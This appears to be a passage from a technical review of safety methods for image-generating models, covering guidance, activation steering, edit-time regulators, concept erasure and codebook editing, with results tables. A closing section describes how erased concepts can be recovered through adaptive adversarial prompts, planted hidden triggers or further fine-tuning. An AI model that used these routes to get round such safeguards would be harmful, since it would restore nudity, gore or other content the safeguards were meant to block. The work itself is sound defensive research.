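Shakibania and colleagues used both methods as baselines for Obliviate, their technique for erasing concepts from a model's weights. Liquid and Janus-Pro are unified models. The table gives the CDR for nudity, as a percentage, on four sets of prompts: T2I-RiskyPrompt, which people have validated; I2P, which contains real user prompts; and Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, which contain indirect or optimised prompts meant to defeat safety methods. The FID column is for harmless prompts.

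| Model | Method | T2I-RiskyPrompt | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | None | 45.8 | 17.8 | 91.6 | 20.3 | 14.24 |
| Liquid | Negative prompt | 17.7 | 7.7 | 35.8 | 7.6 | 16.24 |
| Liquid | SLD* | 25.2 | 6.7 | 59.0 | 7.3 | 15.09 |
| Emu3-Gen | None | 45.9 | 7.7 | 82.1 | 23.8 | 12.14 |
| Emu3-Gen | Negative prompt | 10.3 | 3.4 | 24.2 | 3.2 | 15.80 |
| Emu3-Gen | SLD* | 20.4 | 2.6 | 48.4 | 5.3 | 15.09 |
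| Janus-Pro | None | 62.1 | 14.4 | 55.8 | 18.7 | 12.39 |
| Janus-Pro | Negative prompt | 18.5 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 13.74 |
| Janus-Pro | SLD* | 50.4 | 20.3 | 22.1 | 5.7 | 18.32 |

Negative prompting lowered the CDR in all twelve comparisons, usually by more than half, so the technique works on image tokens as well as noise predictions. But it still lets through a lot of nudity. On Liquid, the Ring-A-Bell prompts produced nudity 35.8% of the time, down from 91.6%.

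SLD* did worse than plain negative prompting on T2I-RiskyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell with every model. With Liquid, it reduced the CDR on Ring-A-Bell only to 59.0%. The Ring-A-Bell percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 95, so the set probably has 95 prompts, and the gap between the two methods on Liquid would be 22 images. That gap is too large to be due to chance, though smaller differences on Ring-A-Bell mean little. On I2P and MMA-Diffusion, the two methods' results are mostly close.

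On Janus-Pro, SLD* made the result on I2P worse, raising the CDR from 14.4% to 20.3%. Shakibania and colleagues do not explain this. The same settings also damaged Janus-Pro's harmless images far more than negative prompting did, so the threshold and scale may not suit the range of the model's logits. A developer who applies the method to another model should expect to retune it and check that it has not increased the harm.

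Negative prompting raised FID by 1.4 to 3.7 points. SLD* raised it by 0.9 on Liquid and 5.9 on Janus-Pro. Its effect on Emu3-Gen is uncertain because the paper lists the same FID and CLIP scores for SLD* on Emu3-Gen as on Liquid, which looks like a copying error. CLIP scores hardly changed under either method, so the models still followed harmless prompts, though the image statistics shifted somewhat. The paper does not report whether the images for *harmful* prompts still matched the rest of the request.

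Other concepts proved harder to suppress. For bloody scenes, negative prompting reduced the CDR from 87.7% to 66.2% on Liquid, from 86.9% to 62.3% on Emu3-Gen, and only from 94.7% to 90.9% on Janus-Pro. For the Coca-Cola logo, the CDR was still 73.6% on Liquid, 58.1% on Emu3-Gen and 63.3% on Janus-Pro, down from between 87.8% and 98.7%. The test prompts name the brand ("A woman holding a Coca-Cola bottle"), and the formula has the least effect in that case. That would explain why negative prompting can nearly remove a logo in a toy example, even at η = 2, but leaves most logos in place at Liquid's default of 7.

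The measured improvement for logos depends on the judge, though. The figures above come from a majority vote of three open models. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the same images, Liquid's rate fell much more in relative terms, from 74.8% to 30.6%.

Negative prompting can also lower image quality while barely suppressing the target. When Liquid was given "Van Gogh" as the style to suppress, the similarity score between its images and a text description of that style fell only from 24.52 to 24.40, while FID, which is higher for worse images, rose from 14.24 to 18.34.

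### Changing hidden states during generation

Guidance combines finished predictions, but a developer can instead intervene earlier, in the hidden states from which the model computes them. The simplest method adds one steering vector, computed from safe and unsafe prompts, to every hidden state. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that such linear steering tends to degrade harmless images, and propose Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT) to fix this.

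To isolate what makes a prompt unsafe, the researchers built a dataset of 2,300 prompt pairs, 100 for each of 23 kinds of harm. The two prompts in a pair differ as little as possible. For example, one pair describes a spiderweb tattoo on someone's elbow, with and without a swastika in the centre. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the pairs, and the researchers used a text-embedding model to check that the prompts in each pair had similar meanings.

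A fixed vector moves every hidden state by the same amount, whether or not the prompt was harmful. A state that was already safe can end up in a region hidden states rarely occupy, and the later layers then produce a distorted picture. A single direction may also be wrong for some unsafe states. In a two-dimensional simulation, two clusters had to move inwards and two outwards, and the average direction suited none of them.

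CAT replaces the fixed vector with a shift that depends on the current state:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, C(\bar{h})\,(T(\bar{h}) - \bar{h})$$

Here h̄ is the average hidden state over all tokens at a layer, and T is a small neural network that maps unsafe states to their safe counterparts. C is a gate that equals 1 if h̄ lies in the region where unsafe prompts usually fall and 0 otherwise, so a harmless prompt should pass through unchanged. One version of the gate checks whether every coordinate lies within the range seen for unsafe prompts. Another measures the distance from the centre of the unsafe states, adjusted for how they spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). Training can also penalise any change T makes to safe states.

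The researchers tested CAT on Z-Image, a diffusion model, and Infinity, an autoregressive one. Neither is a unified model. The table gives the ASR on unsafe prompts and the CLIP score on harmless ones. Linear-ACT is an earlier method that rescales and shifts each coordinate of the hidden state separately.

| Model | Method | Gate | ASR (%) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | None | – | 33.9 | 0.35 |
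| Z-Image | Fixed vector | None | 10.9 | 0.34 |
| Z-Image | Linear-ACT | None | 1.7 | 0.08 |
| Z-Image | Linear-ACT | Coordinate range | 2.6 | 0.22 |
| Z-Image | CAT | None | 7.0 | 0.33 |
| Infinity | None | – | 31.7 | 0.33 |
| Infinity | Fixed vector | None | 12.2 | 0.32 |
| Infinity | Linear-ACT | None | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| Infinity | Linear-ACT | Mahalanobis | 2.6 | 0.16 |
| Infinity | CAT | None | 2.2 | 0.18 |
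| Infinity | CAT | Coordinate range | 4.8 | 0.32 |

A low ASR can be misleading. Linear-ACT eliminated unsafe images on Infinity, but its CLIP score on harmless prompts was only 0.07, meaning the model produced little more than noise. Gating restored some of the quality. With CAT on Infinity, it raised the CLIP score from 0.18 to 0.32 and let through only a few more unsafe images.

The results are less bad for the plain steering vector, which lowered CLIP score by only 0.01 on either model at its best strength. On Z-Image, CAT beats it by 3.9 percentage points, but the test used only a tenth of the pairs, so the difference is about nine images out of 230. CAT's lead is clearer on Infinity. The best version of CAT on Z-Image also had no gate and relied on the training penalty to protect harmless images. The evidence for conditioning therefore comes mainly from the Infinity results and from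 comparisons with the more aggressive linear methods.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that a developer should steer the text and image parts of a model together. The results on Infinity support this, since steering both parts reduced the ASR to 4.8%, while steering either part alone left it above 30%. But on Z-Image, steering only the text encoder gave a lower ASR than steering both parts (2.2% versus 7.0%), at almost the same CLIP score. Steering only the image part did nothing useful on either model. It is unclear from these results what would happen in a unified model, where one set of weights may process both kinds of token, and the transfer of steering vectors from text to images needs to be tested separately.

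CAT may also fail to intervene when an image contains a small unsafe detail in a large harmless scene, because its gate depends on an average over all tokens.

### When the harm comes from an uploaded picture

All of these methods start from the text of a prompt. In image editing, the text can be harmless while the uploaded picture is not, as when a user asks the model to add a necklace to a photograph of a naked person. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR) to cover this case as well. They tested it on FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-Kontext, flow-matching models that only generate and edit images. "Unified" means that UVR handles both tasks.

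In these models, the text, the uploaded image and the image being generated exchange information through attention. Yang and colleagues measured how much attention flowed between them at each step. When the model generated an image from text, the prompt had most of its influence in the first three steps, and after that the image tokens attended mainly to one another. When the model edited an image, the uploaded image dominated for most of the process.

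UVR looks for trouble in the picture being drawn, so it does not matter whether the text or the upload caused it. It works in three stages:

1. Before deployment, the developer generates a few unsafe images and stores the model's internal vectors for the offending patches. Two images, which yield 29 such vectors, were enough for nudity.
2. During generation, the software compares each patch of the emerging picture with the stored vectors and marks connected regions where the similarity exceeds a threshold.
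3. For marked patches, it weakens attention to the prompt and the uploaded picture, strengthens attention to the safe parts of the drawing and, in the early steps, mixes in random noise to destroy the unsafe content. Later steps then fill the region with something else.

On 1,039 adversarial prompts, UVR reduced the number of images with nudity from 449 to 97, a 78% reduction. The paper's "erase rate" of 91% is higher because it counts every prompt that ended in a safe image, including the 590 whose images were already safe without UVR. Most of the reduction depends on the noise. Without it, 39.4% of the prompts still produced nudity, compared with 9.3% for the full method and 43.2% for the unmodified model.

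The source of the harm affected how well Safe Latent Diffusion compared with UVR. In the editing test, unmodified FLUX.1-Kontext produced 402 unsafe edits from unsafe reference pictures made with the adversarial prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion reduced that to 319 and UVR to 151, while four methods that alter the model's weights or text embeddings left between 390 and 400. For text-to-image requests on the milder I2P prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion did almost as well as UVR, with 46 unsafe images compared with 40.

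This is relevant to unified models, some of which edited pictures into harmful ones in more than half of UniSAFE's cases. BAGEL meets UVR's requirements because it refines the whole picture over many steps and its text and image tokens share attention. In Liquid, by the time the software recognised an unsafe region, it would be too late to change it. Yang and colleagues also caution that UVR suits only content that is unacceptable in any context, because it can't distinguish a medical illustration from pornography.

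### Whether BAGEL can use the diffusion formulas unchanged

Because BAGEL uses rectified flow, its network predicts a direction, or velocity, instead of noise. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, set out the relation between the two. If a noisy image is the mixture x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ of a clean image x₀ and pure noise x₁, then the velocity is:

$$v(x_t) = -\frac{1}{1-t}\,x_t - \frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t)$$

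The x_t term is the same for every prompt. Classifier-free guidance multiplies one prediction by η and the other by 1 − η. These weights add up to 1, so the x_t term is unchanged and the gradients combine exactly as they do in a diffusion model. Negative prompting uses the same weights, so both formulas also work for flow models, with v in place of ε.

Safe Latent Diffusion needs an adjustment because it compares differences between noise predictions with a fixed threshold and caps the correction at a fixed value. By the same relation, the difference between two velocities equals the difference between the corresponding noise predictions divided by 1 − t. The velocity difference is therefore twice as large halfway through generation and ten times as large when the image is still 90% noise, so the original settings would behave differently from step to step. Multiplying the velocity differences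 by 1 − t before the comparison would restore the original behaviour.

Tests on flow models that are not unified give mixed results. Safe Latent Diffusion reduced nudity in FLUX.1-dev from 207 to 46 of 854 images on I2P, and from 449 to 220 of 1,039 on the adversarial prompts, with no loss in FID. It took 31 seconds per image, compared with 19 for the unmodified model and at most 25 for UVR. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that Safe Denoiser, which pushes each denoising step away from a set of unsafe examples, barely improved Stable Diffusion 3. Averaged over seven kinds of harm, the share of successful images rose from 41.2% to 43.1%, compared with 65.0% for the paper's own method.

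The number of steps also matters, because guidance of this kind makes a small correction at each step and relies on the corrections adding up. Choi and Yoon point out that in a model that finishes in four steps, weak guidance has no effect and strong guidance spoils the image. Their alternative, VESFlow, uses a nudity detector to estimate how unsafe the finished image would be, and adjusts the velocity more strongly as that estimate rises. On a four-step model, it reduced the ASR to 15.2% on Ring-A-Bell and 7.5% on MMA-Diffusion. *Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) also varies the strength of its negative guidance, increasing it where the current image is more likely under the unwanted prompt relative to the wanted prompt. Both approaches should alter harmless images less than constant guidance does.

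BAGEL is less exposed to the problem of few steps, because *BAGEL-7B-MoT*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM software, gives a default of 50 steps. The guide also lists a negative prompt as an option for image generation, so developers can already use the method. However, its example, "blurry, low quality, distorted", is about image quality, and the guide includes no safety test. No one appears to have published figures for negative prompting, Safe Latent Diffusion, CAT or UVR on BAGEL.

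BAGEL's own guidance also differs from the standard form, so results from FLUX may not hold for it. *UniT* (2026), which trains BAGEL to revise its images over several rounds, applies guidance for the text instruction at a scale of 4 and then guidance for the pictures in the conversation at a scale of 2. Multiplied out, the final velocity is:

$$v = 8\,v_{\text{text+images}} - 6\,v_{\text{images only}} - v_{\text{no images}}$$

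The weights still add up to 1, so the conversion from diffusion remains valid. A negative prompt would go into the middle term, where its weight of 6 gives it a strong influence. But the last term pushes the result away from what the model would draw without the pictures, and so towards the pictures. If the user has uploaded a nude photograph, this term counteracts the negative prompt.

After combining the predictions, BAGEL can also rescale the result, which verl-omni's *BAGEL-7B-MoT FlowGRPO training* lists as one of its differences from the image model Qwen-Image. Rescaling that keeps the velocity from growing too large would also weaken a strong safety correction. A guidance strength that works in FLUX could therefore have much less effect in BAGEL, so a developer would need to measure both CDR and image quality with rescaling on.

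## Erasing a concept from the model's weights

Unlike guidance, concept erasure changes the model's weights, so it works no matter what software runs the model. Researchers developed erasure for diffusion models and have since adapted it to unified models such as Liquid and Janus-Pro. The best method so far nearly eliminates a brand logo and removes most nudity, but it leaves a lot of gore and becomes less effective as developers erase more concepts.

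### How erasure works in diffusion models

Most of this work descends from Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. ESD uses two copies of one model, a frozen "teacher" and a "student" that trains. It needs no new pictures, because, as *CRCE* (2025) explains, the frozen copy supplies the training signal from what it already knows. Each training step works as follows:

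1. The software generates a partly denoised image from the name of the concept.
2. The teacher predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt (ε_c) and once with an empty prompt (ε_∅).
3. The software combines the two predictions into a target that points away from the concept.
4. The student, given the concept's name, adjusts its weights to bring its own prediction closer to the target.

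The target is:

$$\epsilon_{tgt} = \epsilon_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

This is the classifier-free guidance formula with a minus sign in front of η, so it reverses the effect of the prompt. After training, the student responds to the concept's name as the teacher would if guidance were pushing it away from the concept.

The same formula applies to the scores for an image token. Suppose the candidates are a logo fragment, plain metal and background. With the prompt "Coca-Cola logo", the teacher's scores are z_c = (3, 0.5, 0), and with an empty prompt they are z_∅ = (1, 1, 0). At η = 1, the target is (1, 1, 0) − (2, −0.5, 0) = (−1, 1.5, 0). After a softmax, the logo's probability falls from 88% to 6%, and plain metal's rises from 7% to 77%. Copying the teacher's behaviour with an empty prompt would have left the logo at 42%.

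Erasure trains the student on requests that name the concept, which are the ones where negative prompting can backfire. But *CRCE* points out that ESD accounts only for the concept it removes. The training target doesn't protect unrelated concepts or ensure that synonyms are also removed.

### Why the formula fails on image tokens

In a diffusion model, the teacher makes both predictions from the same noisy image, so they differ only because of the prompt. Applying the same method directly to image tokens means generating two separate pictures with the teacher, one from the concept's name and one from an empty prompt, and comparing the scores at the same position in each. After a few rows, the pictures may have nothing in common. If one shows a can on a kitchen table and the other a beach, the difference between the scores mostly reflects the difference between kitchens and beaches. Training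 on that difference pushes the student away from kitchens as well as logos.

Shakibania and colleagues found that the two sets of scores diverged strongly under this scheme. When they used it on Liquid, the model could no longer draw coherent images well before it stopped drawing the Coca-Cola logo.

Another problem is that most tokens in a harmful picture are harmless. A picture of a nude in a living room also contains a sofa, a wall and a carpet, and an update at a random position usually changes how the model draws one of those. *EAR* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2025) applied ESD to randomly chosen patches in Janus-Pro. Parts of the images collapsed, and a model trained to unlearn "nudity" still drew it when the prompt said "naked". The paper attributes this partly to the language model inside Janus-Pro, which distinguishes between related words more finely than the text encoders in older diffusion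 models.

### EAR

Fan and colleagues designed the Erasure Autoregressive Model (EAR) to limit this damage. EAR replaces the empty prompt with a harmless one that differs from the harmful prompt only in the target concept. Several language models write these pairs of prompts, and the student learns to respond to the harmful prompt as the teacher responds to the harmless one.

EAR then groups the tokens into windows. It adds up the loss over each window before updating the weights, so that no single token determines the change. If a window's total loss is below a threshold, EAR skips that window, on the assumption that it doesn't contain the concept. The best window length was 100 tokens for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for the style of Van Gogh. Janus-Pro's 576 tokens form a 24×24 grid, so these windows cover about four rows, two rows and one row. Fan and colleagues suggest that larger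 concepts need longer windows, but a painting style covers the whole picture and did best with the shortest window.

The method was also sensitive to the number of layers trained. Training four was too weak to erase the concept, while training eight or ten damaged unrelated concepts, so Fan and colleagues chose five.

On 1,539 prompts that hint at nudity, EAR reduced nude images from 888 (57.7%) to 382 (24.8%), but FID on ordinary captions nearly doubled, from 25.37 to 50.42. Churches and Van Gogh's style were easier to erase. Classifiers found them in every image from the original model, but after erasure found churches in 11% of images and Van Gogh's style in 8%. FID rose only to 29.63 for churches and 32.33 for Van Gogh's style. The church and Van Gogh results may somewhat overstate EAR's success, because Fan and colleagues used the same classifiers to select the training prompts and to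 score the images.

Fan and colleagues also noticed that Janus-Pro produced nearly the same picture, a blue sky above a dark silhouette, for many different nudity prompts. This happened both before and after erasure, apparently when the model failed to interpret the wording. A nudity detector scores such a picture as safe, so some of the images counted as safe result from this failure and are not evidence that erasure worked.

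### Obliviate's three changes

Shakibania and colleagues released Obliviate in June 2026. It returns to ESD's empty prompt and fixes the drift between the two predictions directly.

First, the teacher draws one complete picture from the harmful prompt, and both predictions start from that picture. At position k, the target is:

$$z_{tgt}^{(k)} = z(\hat{x}_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\,[z(\hat{x}_{<k}, c) - z(\hat{x}_{<k}, \varnothing)]$$

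Here x̂_{<k} is the part of the harmful picture before position k. The only remaining difference between the predictions is whether the teacher is given the prompt. With an empty prompt, the teacher tends to continue a half-drawn harmful picture in a more neutral way, so the predictions differ most at the tokens that continue the concept. For a patch of carpet, the two predictions are almost equal, so the target is nearly the same as the teacher's original prediction and the student's prediction needs little change.

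Obliviate also trains on every position at once. A language model computes the predictions for all the tokens in a finished sequence in parallel, so one picture from Liquid supplies 1,024 training signals. In a test on Liquid, training on one position at a time had erased nothing after 40 steps, while training on the whole sequence had a visible effect within 20.

The remaining change concerns the loss. A simple approach would pick one token from the target distribution and train the student to predict it. But many image tokens look almost alike, and it hardly matters which of several grey patches the model chooses. Obliviate instead compares the student's whole distribution with the target using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match:

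$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \sum_{v} p_{tgt}^{(k)}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{tgt}^{(k)}(v)}{p_{\theta}^{(k)}(v)}$$

The inner sum runs over every token v in the visual vocabulary, and p_θ is the student's distribution. In the logo example, the divergence is 1.87 before training. Training reduces it by moving probability from the logo to metal and background in the target's proportions.

The KL loss mainly improves image quality. Liquid's FID after nudity erasure was 15.41 with the KL loss and 23.24 with single-token targets. Detection rates differed by about two percentage points or less on all four test sets, and single-token targets did slightly better on one.

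Shakibania and colleagues implement all this with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices that a developer can later merge into the original weights. Erasing the Coca-Cola logo from Liquid took 30 training steps, while nudity and gore took 1,000 each.

### Results for nudity, gore and a logo

The table gives CDR as a percentage. FID is measured on harmless prompts for the nudity-erased model. "Fine-tuning" is a simple alternative in which Shakibania and colleagues inserted the unwanted concept into 1,000 ordinary prompts and trained the model to draw the original picture anyway.

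| Model | Method | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, T2I-RiskyPrompt | Gore | Coca-Cola logo | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | None | 91.6 | 45.8 | 87.7 | 94.6 | 14.24 |
| Liquid | Fine-tuning | 45.3 | 27.3 | 79.5 | 14.2 | 14.60 |
| Liquid | Obliviate | 3.2 | 3.7 | 39.1 | 5.2 | 15.41 |
| Emu3-Gen | None | 82.1 | 45.9 | 86.9 | 98.7 | 12.14 |
| Emu3-Gen | Fine-tuning | 61.1 | 28.0 | 76.7 | 64.0 | 12.82 |
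| Emu3-Gen | Obliviate | 11.6 | 5.0 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 15.33 |
| Janus-Pro | None | 55.8 | 62.1 | 94.7 | 87.8 | 12.39 |
| Janus-Pro | Fine-tuning | 51.0 | 45.7 | 86.2 | 32.2 | 11.86 |
| Janus-Pro | EAR | 11.6 | 28.3 | 88.1 | 85.6 | 31.63 |
| Janus-Pro | Obliviate | 1.1 | 18.1 | 77.8 | 0.2 | 12.31 |

Obliviate's clearest success is on Liquid, where it cut the number of times Ring-A-Bell prompts produced nudity from 87 out of 95 to 3. Fine-tuning left nearly half of that nudity. Fine-tuning teaches the model to ignore a particular word, but many Ring-A-Bell prompts elicit nudity without using the obvious words.

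On Janus-Pro, EAR and Obliviate both suppress most nudity, but EAR's FID is 31.63, while Obliviate's is 12.31, about the same as the unmodified model's. Sample images from the EAR model look alike and often do not match their prompts, so part of its low nudity detection rate may come from damage to the model. Shakibania and colleagues used EAR's published weights for nudity but had to train their own versions for gore and the logo, so EAR's poor results on those two could be due to unsuitable settings.

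After erasure, Janus-Pro still generated nudity for 18.1% of the T2I-RiskyPrompt requests, almost the same rate as with plain negative prompting. For this model on these prompts, the only advantage of retraining the weights was that the change is permanent.

Gore was much harder to erase. Obliviate reduced it by more than half on Liquid, but only from 94.7% to 77.8% on Janus-Pro, despite a stronger setting than it used for nudity. Gore may involve wounds, blood, corpses or horror scenery, and one target prompt may not cover them all. The measurement may also contribute, because Q16, the classifier for this test, flags bloody "or otherwise inappropriate" content. A picture that lost its blood but remained disturbing could still count as a failure.

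The logo, by contrast, always looks much the same. After erasure, a majority vote of three models detected it in only 1 of Janus-Pro's 556 test images, and Gemini 3 Flash detected it in 6. The two counts differ more for Liquid, with 29 detections by the vote and 14 by Gemini, but both are much lower than before erasure.

Stronger erasure usually reduces image quality. On Emu3-Gen, raising the erasure strength η from 1 to 2 cut nudity on Ring-A-Bell from 11.6% to 5.3%, but FID worsened from 15.33 to 25.62. Higher values harmed Liquid less, and Janus-Pro needed a value of about 10, so a developer would have to tune η again for each model.

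### The wording of the erased concept

Obliviate needs a prompt that describes what to erase, and whether it works can depend on the wording. For the logo, Shakibania and colleagues tried the plain name, "Coca-Cola logo", and a visual description of white handwritten script on a red background. The CDR on Emu3-Gen fell to 4.1% with the name but was still 91.2% with the description. On Liquid, it was 5.2% with the name and 54.5% with the description.

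For nudity, the longer prompt worked better. The single word "nudity" left an average CDR of 27.8% on Emu3-Gen across the four test sets, while a list that added "pornography", "naked body" and similar terms left 4.8%.

These results suggest that erasure partly changes how the model responds to certain words, rather than simply removing its ability to draw something. If training had destroyed the ability to draw the logo, erasing it by visual description should have worked almost as well as erasing it by name. The important test would be the reverse, erasing the logo by name and then requesting red cans with flowing white script. Shakibania and colleagues do not report that test, and the example prompts they print for the logo experiment all name the brand.

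### Erasing several concepts at once

Obliviate is weakest at removing many concepts, which a developer would want to do. Shakibania and colleagues trained separate LoRA matrices on Janus-Pro for everyday objects, such as a parachute and a garbage truck, and then merged the matrices. The table shows how often the model still drew the objects that should have been erased.

| Number of erased objects | Average CDR (%) |
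|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 25.1 |
| 5 | 47.6 |

The likely cause is that every set of matrices changes the same layers, so merging one set disturbs the others. Training on all the objects together might avoid this, but the paper tests only merging. FID remained stable, but GenEval scores fell from 79.4 to about 74 or 75, so the model followed prompts less accurately.

Five objects is far fewer than the thousands of logos and real people that a commercial image generator may need to avoid. Erasure is also poorly suited to harms that have no single subject, because a fraudulent document or a harassing picture can consist entirely of things the model must be able to draw.

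### Models that draw from coarse to fine

Some autoregressive models predict a very small version of the whole picture and then add detail at larger and larger scales, rather than drawing patch by patch. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed VARE for these "next-scale" models in *Closing the Safety Gap* and tested it on Infinity. They ran into the same difficulty as with image tokens, because a mismatch at a coarse scale affects every finer one and the picture collapses.

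Their solution resembles Obliviate's shared picture, but uses a harmless picture instead of a harmful one. Both copies of the model, teacher and student, start from the coarse scales of a picture generated from a neutral prompt. The student is given the unsafe prompt and learns to continue the picture as the teacher does with the neutral prompt, so it never has to redirect a picture that is already harmful. A refined version, S-VARE, skips tokens that are already nearly correct and adds a loss, absent from Obliviate, that keeps the student's behaviour on neutral prompts close to the teacher's.

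S-VARE reduced the number of sensitive body parts that NudeNet detected from 158 to 5. Detections of ordinary content, which erasure should leave alone, fell from 112 to 57. When Zhong and colleagues used ESD's loss inside their framework, 21 to 26 sensitive detections and at most 6 ordinary ones remained, so ESD had also removed nearly all the ordinary content, which a count of nudity alone would not show.

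*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) has since adapted two more diffusion methods, MACE and EraseAnything, to next-scale models. MACE rewrites the cross-attention modules that feed the prompt into an image generator. Liquid and Janus-Pro pass text and image tokens through the same attention layers and have no separate cross-attention modules, so methods that rewrite those modules will not transfer to them directly. Infinity is not a unified model either, so these results provide little evidence of how erasure affects a model that also generates text.

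### Editing the codebook instead

*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) leaves the network alone and edits the codebook, the table that assigns a vector to each image token. The model receives these vectors as input while it draws, and the decoder turns them into pixels, so changing the table changes every picture. The method has four steps:

1. The model draws pictures from a set of risky prompts and judges for itself which ones are harmful. It then rewrites the prompts behind the harmful pictures into safe versions and draws those too.
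2. For each pair, the software subtracts the codebook vectors of the safe picture from those of the harmful one, position by position, and averages the differences over all pairs. Singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that account for most of the average difference. These directions form the "harmful space".
3. The software removes the part of every codebook vector that lies in this space.
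4. It fine-tunes the codebook on safe pictures to repair the damage, and restricts the changes to directions that cannot bring the harmful part back.

If the matrix V holds the harmful directions as columns and W is the codebook, the third step is:

$$W' = W\,(I - \lambda V V^\top)$$

Setting λ = 1 removes the harmful part completely. For example, if the harmful direction is (1, 0), the entry (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0, 0.3).

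It is surprising that this works, since a single patch means little without its neighbours. The directions may capture colours and textures that are common in harmful pictures, such as those of bare skin or blood. Erasing them would also alter harmless pictures that contain them, which fits the drop in image quality before the repair step. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score fell from 30.48 to 26.11 after the third step and recovered to 30.19 after the fourth.

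On the I2P prompts, editing the codebook of the smaller, one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro reduced its share of sexual images from 12% to 4%. Other harms fell proportionally less: violence from 39% to 21%, self-harm from 40% to 23% and shocking content from 53% to 32%. The results were similar on VILA-U, Emu3 and three other models. Repeating the procedure with more pairs helped only for about the first three rounds.

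The method did worst when the harm depends on an image's meaning. On a set of prompts that combine a scene with other content to produce an unsafe message, the share of images showing fraud fell only from 22% to 17%. Using human labels instead of the model's own judgments lowered it to 14%, so the model had failed to detect some of the fraud in its own images.

The paper concludes that editing the codebook is better than editing the network's weights, but it tested only one weight-editing method, taken from research on reducing false statements in vision-language models. That method left more sexual images than codebook editing did (7.5% compared with 4.4%) and damaged image quality far more. EAR and Obliviate might have done better. On I2P prompts, Shakibania and colleagues measured nudity rates of 6.0% with EAR and 5.2% with Obliviate. But their unmodified Janus-Pro started from 14.4%,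 compared with 12.8% in the codebook paper, so we can't tell from these figures whether either method would have done better.

Codebook editing also works only on models that have a codebook, so it can't be used on BAGEL. In an open model, a user could undo the edit by copying the original codebook back.

### How someone could recover an erased concept

Shakibania and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker designs prompts against the erased model. The Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion prompts target diffusion models, and wording that works on Stable Diffusion may merely confuse Janus-Pro, as the repeated sky and silhouette suggest. An attacker who has Liquid's weights could search for prompts that work on Liquid, so the 3.2% on Ring-A-Bell is probably not the worst case. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger in the model before erasure and use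 it afterwards to bring the concept back.

The same problem remains for the newest diffusion-style methods. *BEM* (2026), which erases concepts from flow-matching models, warns that adversarial prompts and further fine-tuning can recover them, and that "an erased model should not be the only safeguard". In its own results, erasing Albert Einstein also impaired the model's ability to draw related people. The model could still draw them in 72.7% of attempts, compared with 93.3% for a competing method.

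Ordinary updates might unintentionally bring an erased concept back. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, taught four unified models to draw new subjects and then trained them on tasks such as answering questions about images. The ability to draw the new subjects, which the models had learned late, faded first. In Chameleon, whose image and text processing is the most fully shared of the four, a quality score for the new subjects fell by 16.5 percentage points, while the score for general images fell by 5.8. Erasure is also a late addition, made after the model learned the concept in its original training, so it could wear off when a developer later trains the model on similar tasks. Wang and colleagues did not test erasure, however.

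The tests also cover only one route to a harmful image, generating a picture from a text prompt. Obliviate trains the student with the concept's name in the prompt, which may not help when the harm comes from an uploaded photograph. On FLUX.1-Kontext, methods that alter weights or text embeddings did little against harmful edits to uploaded photographs. None of the erasure studies on unified models tested interleaved output, in which the model alternates between text and images. The model could then describe the erased concept in its own words and illustrate that description, or continue from a picture it generated earlier. Emu3-Gen can't be used to test this because it generates only images.

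Even perfect erasure protects only the copies of a model to which it has been applied. All the models in these experiments were already public in their original form. For an open model, a developer would have to erase the concept before the first release.

### Whether the model can still recognise and discuss the concept

A model asked for an erased concept generates an image without it rather than refusing. EAR, for example, replaces nudity with clothing, and Obliviate turns a branded can into a generic one. The user gets no explanation unless the model can also recognise the request and describe in text what it left out.

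Developers usually want a model to keep this knowledge. The model may need it to answer a medical question, moderate uploaded photographs or check its own pictures. Codebook editing also depends on it, because the model has to recognise harmful images in every round. But for knowledge such as how to build a weapon, a developer would want to remove the written explanation as well as the diagram.

Erasing a concept from the images a model generates may also affect its text. Obliviate's loss is computed only on image tokens, but on Liquid it changes layers that also process words. Shakibania and colleagues tested understanding only on Janus-Pro, using POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects appear in a photograph. The score fell from 87.8 to about 87.5 after they erased up to five objects. This shows that the model kept its general ability to recognize objects, but POPE does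 not focus on the erased ones, so the result doesn't show whether the model could still identify an erased object such as a parachute.

The codebook paper gives only weak evidence that its edit preserves image understanding. Janus scored 29.1 on the image-reasoning test MMMU before the edit and 29.0 after. But Janus processes input images through a separate encoder and uses the codebook only to generate images, so the edit could hardly have affected the score. A fair test would use a model that processes and generates images with the same tokens.

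Experiments on adding concepts provide some indirect evidence. When Wang and colleagues trained models to draw new subjects, Chameleon's scores on understanding tasks fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. Janus-Pro's scores barely fell, even though the training changed a similar number of parameters in its shared backbone. If erasure affects models the same way, Liquid is at greater risk than Janus-Pro, but no one has reported the test for Liquid.

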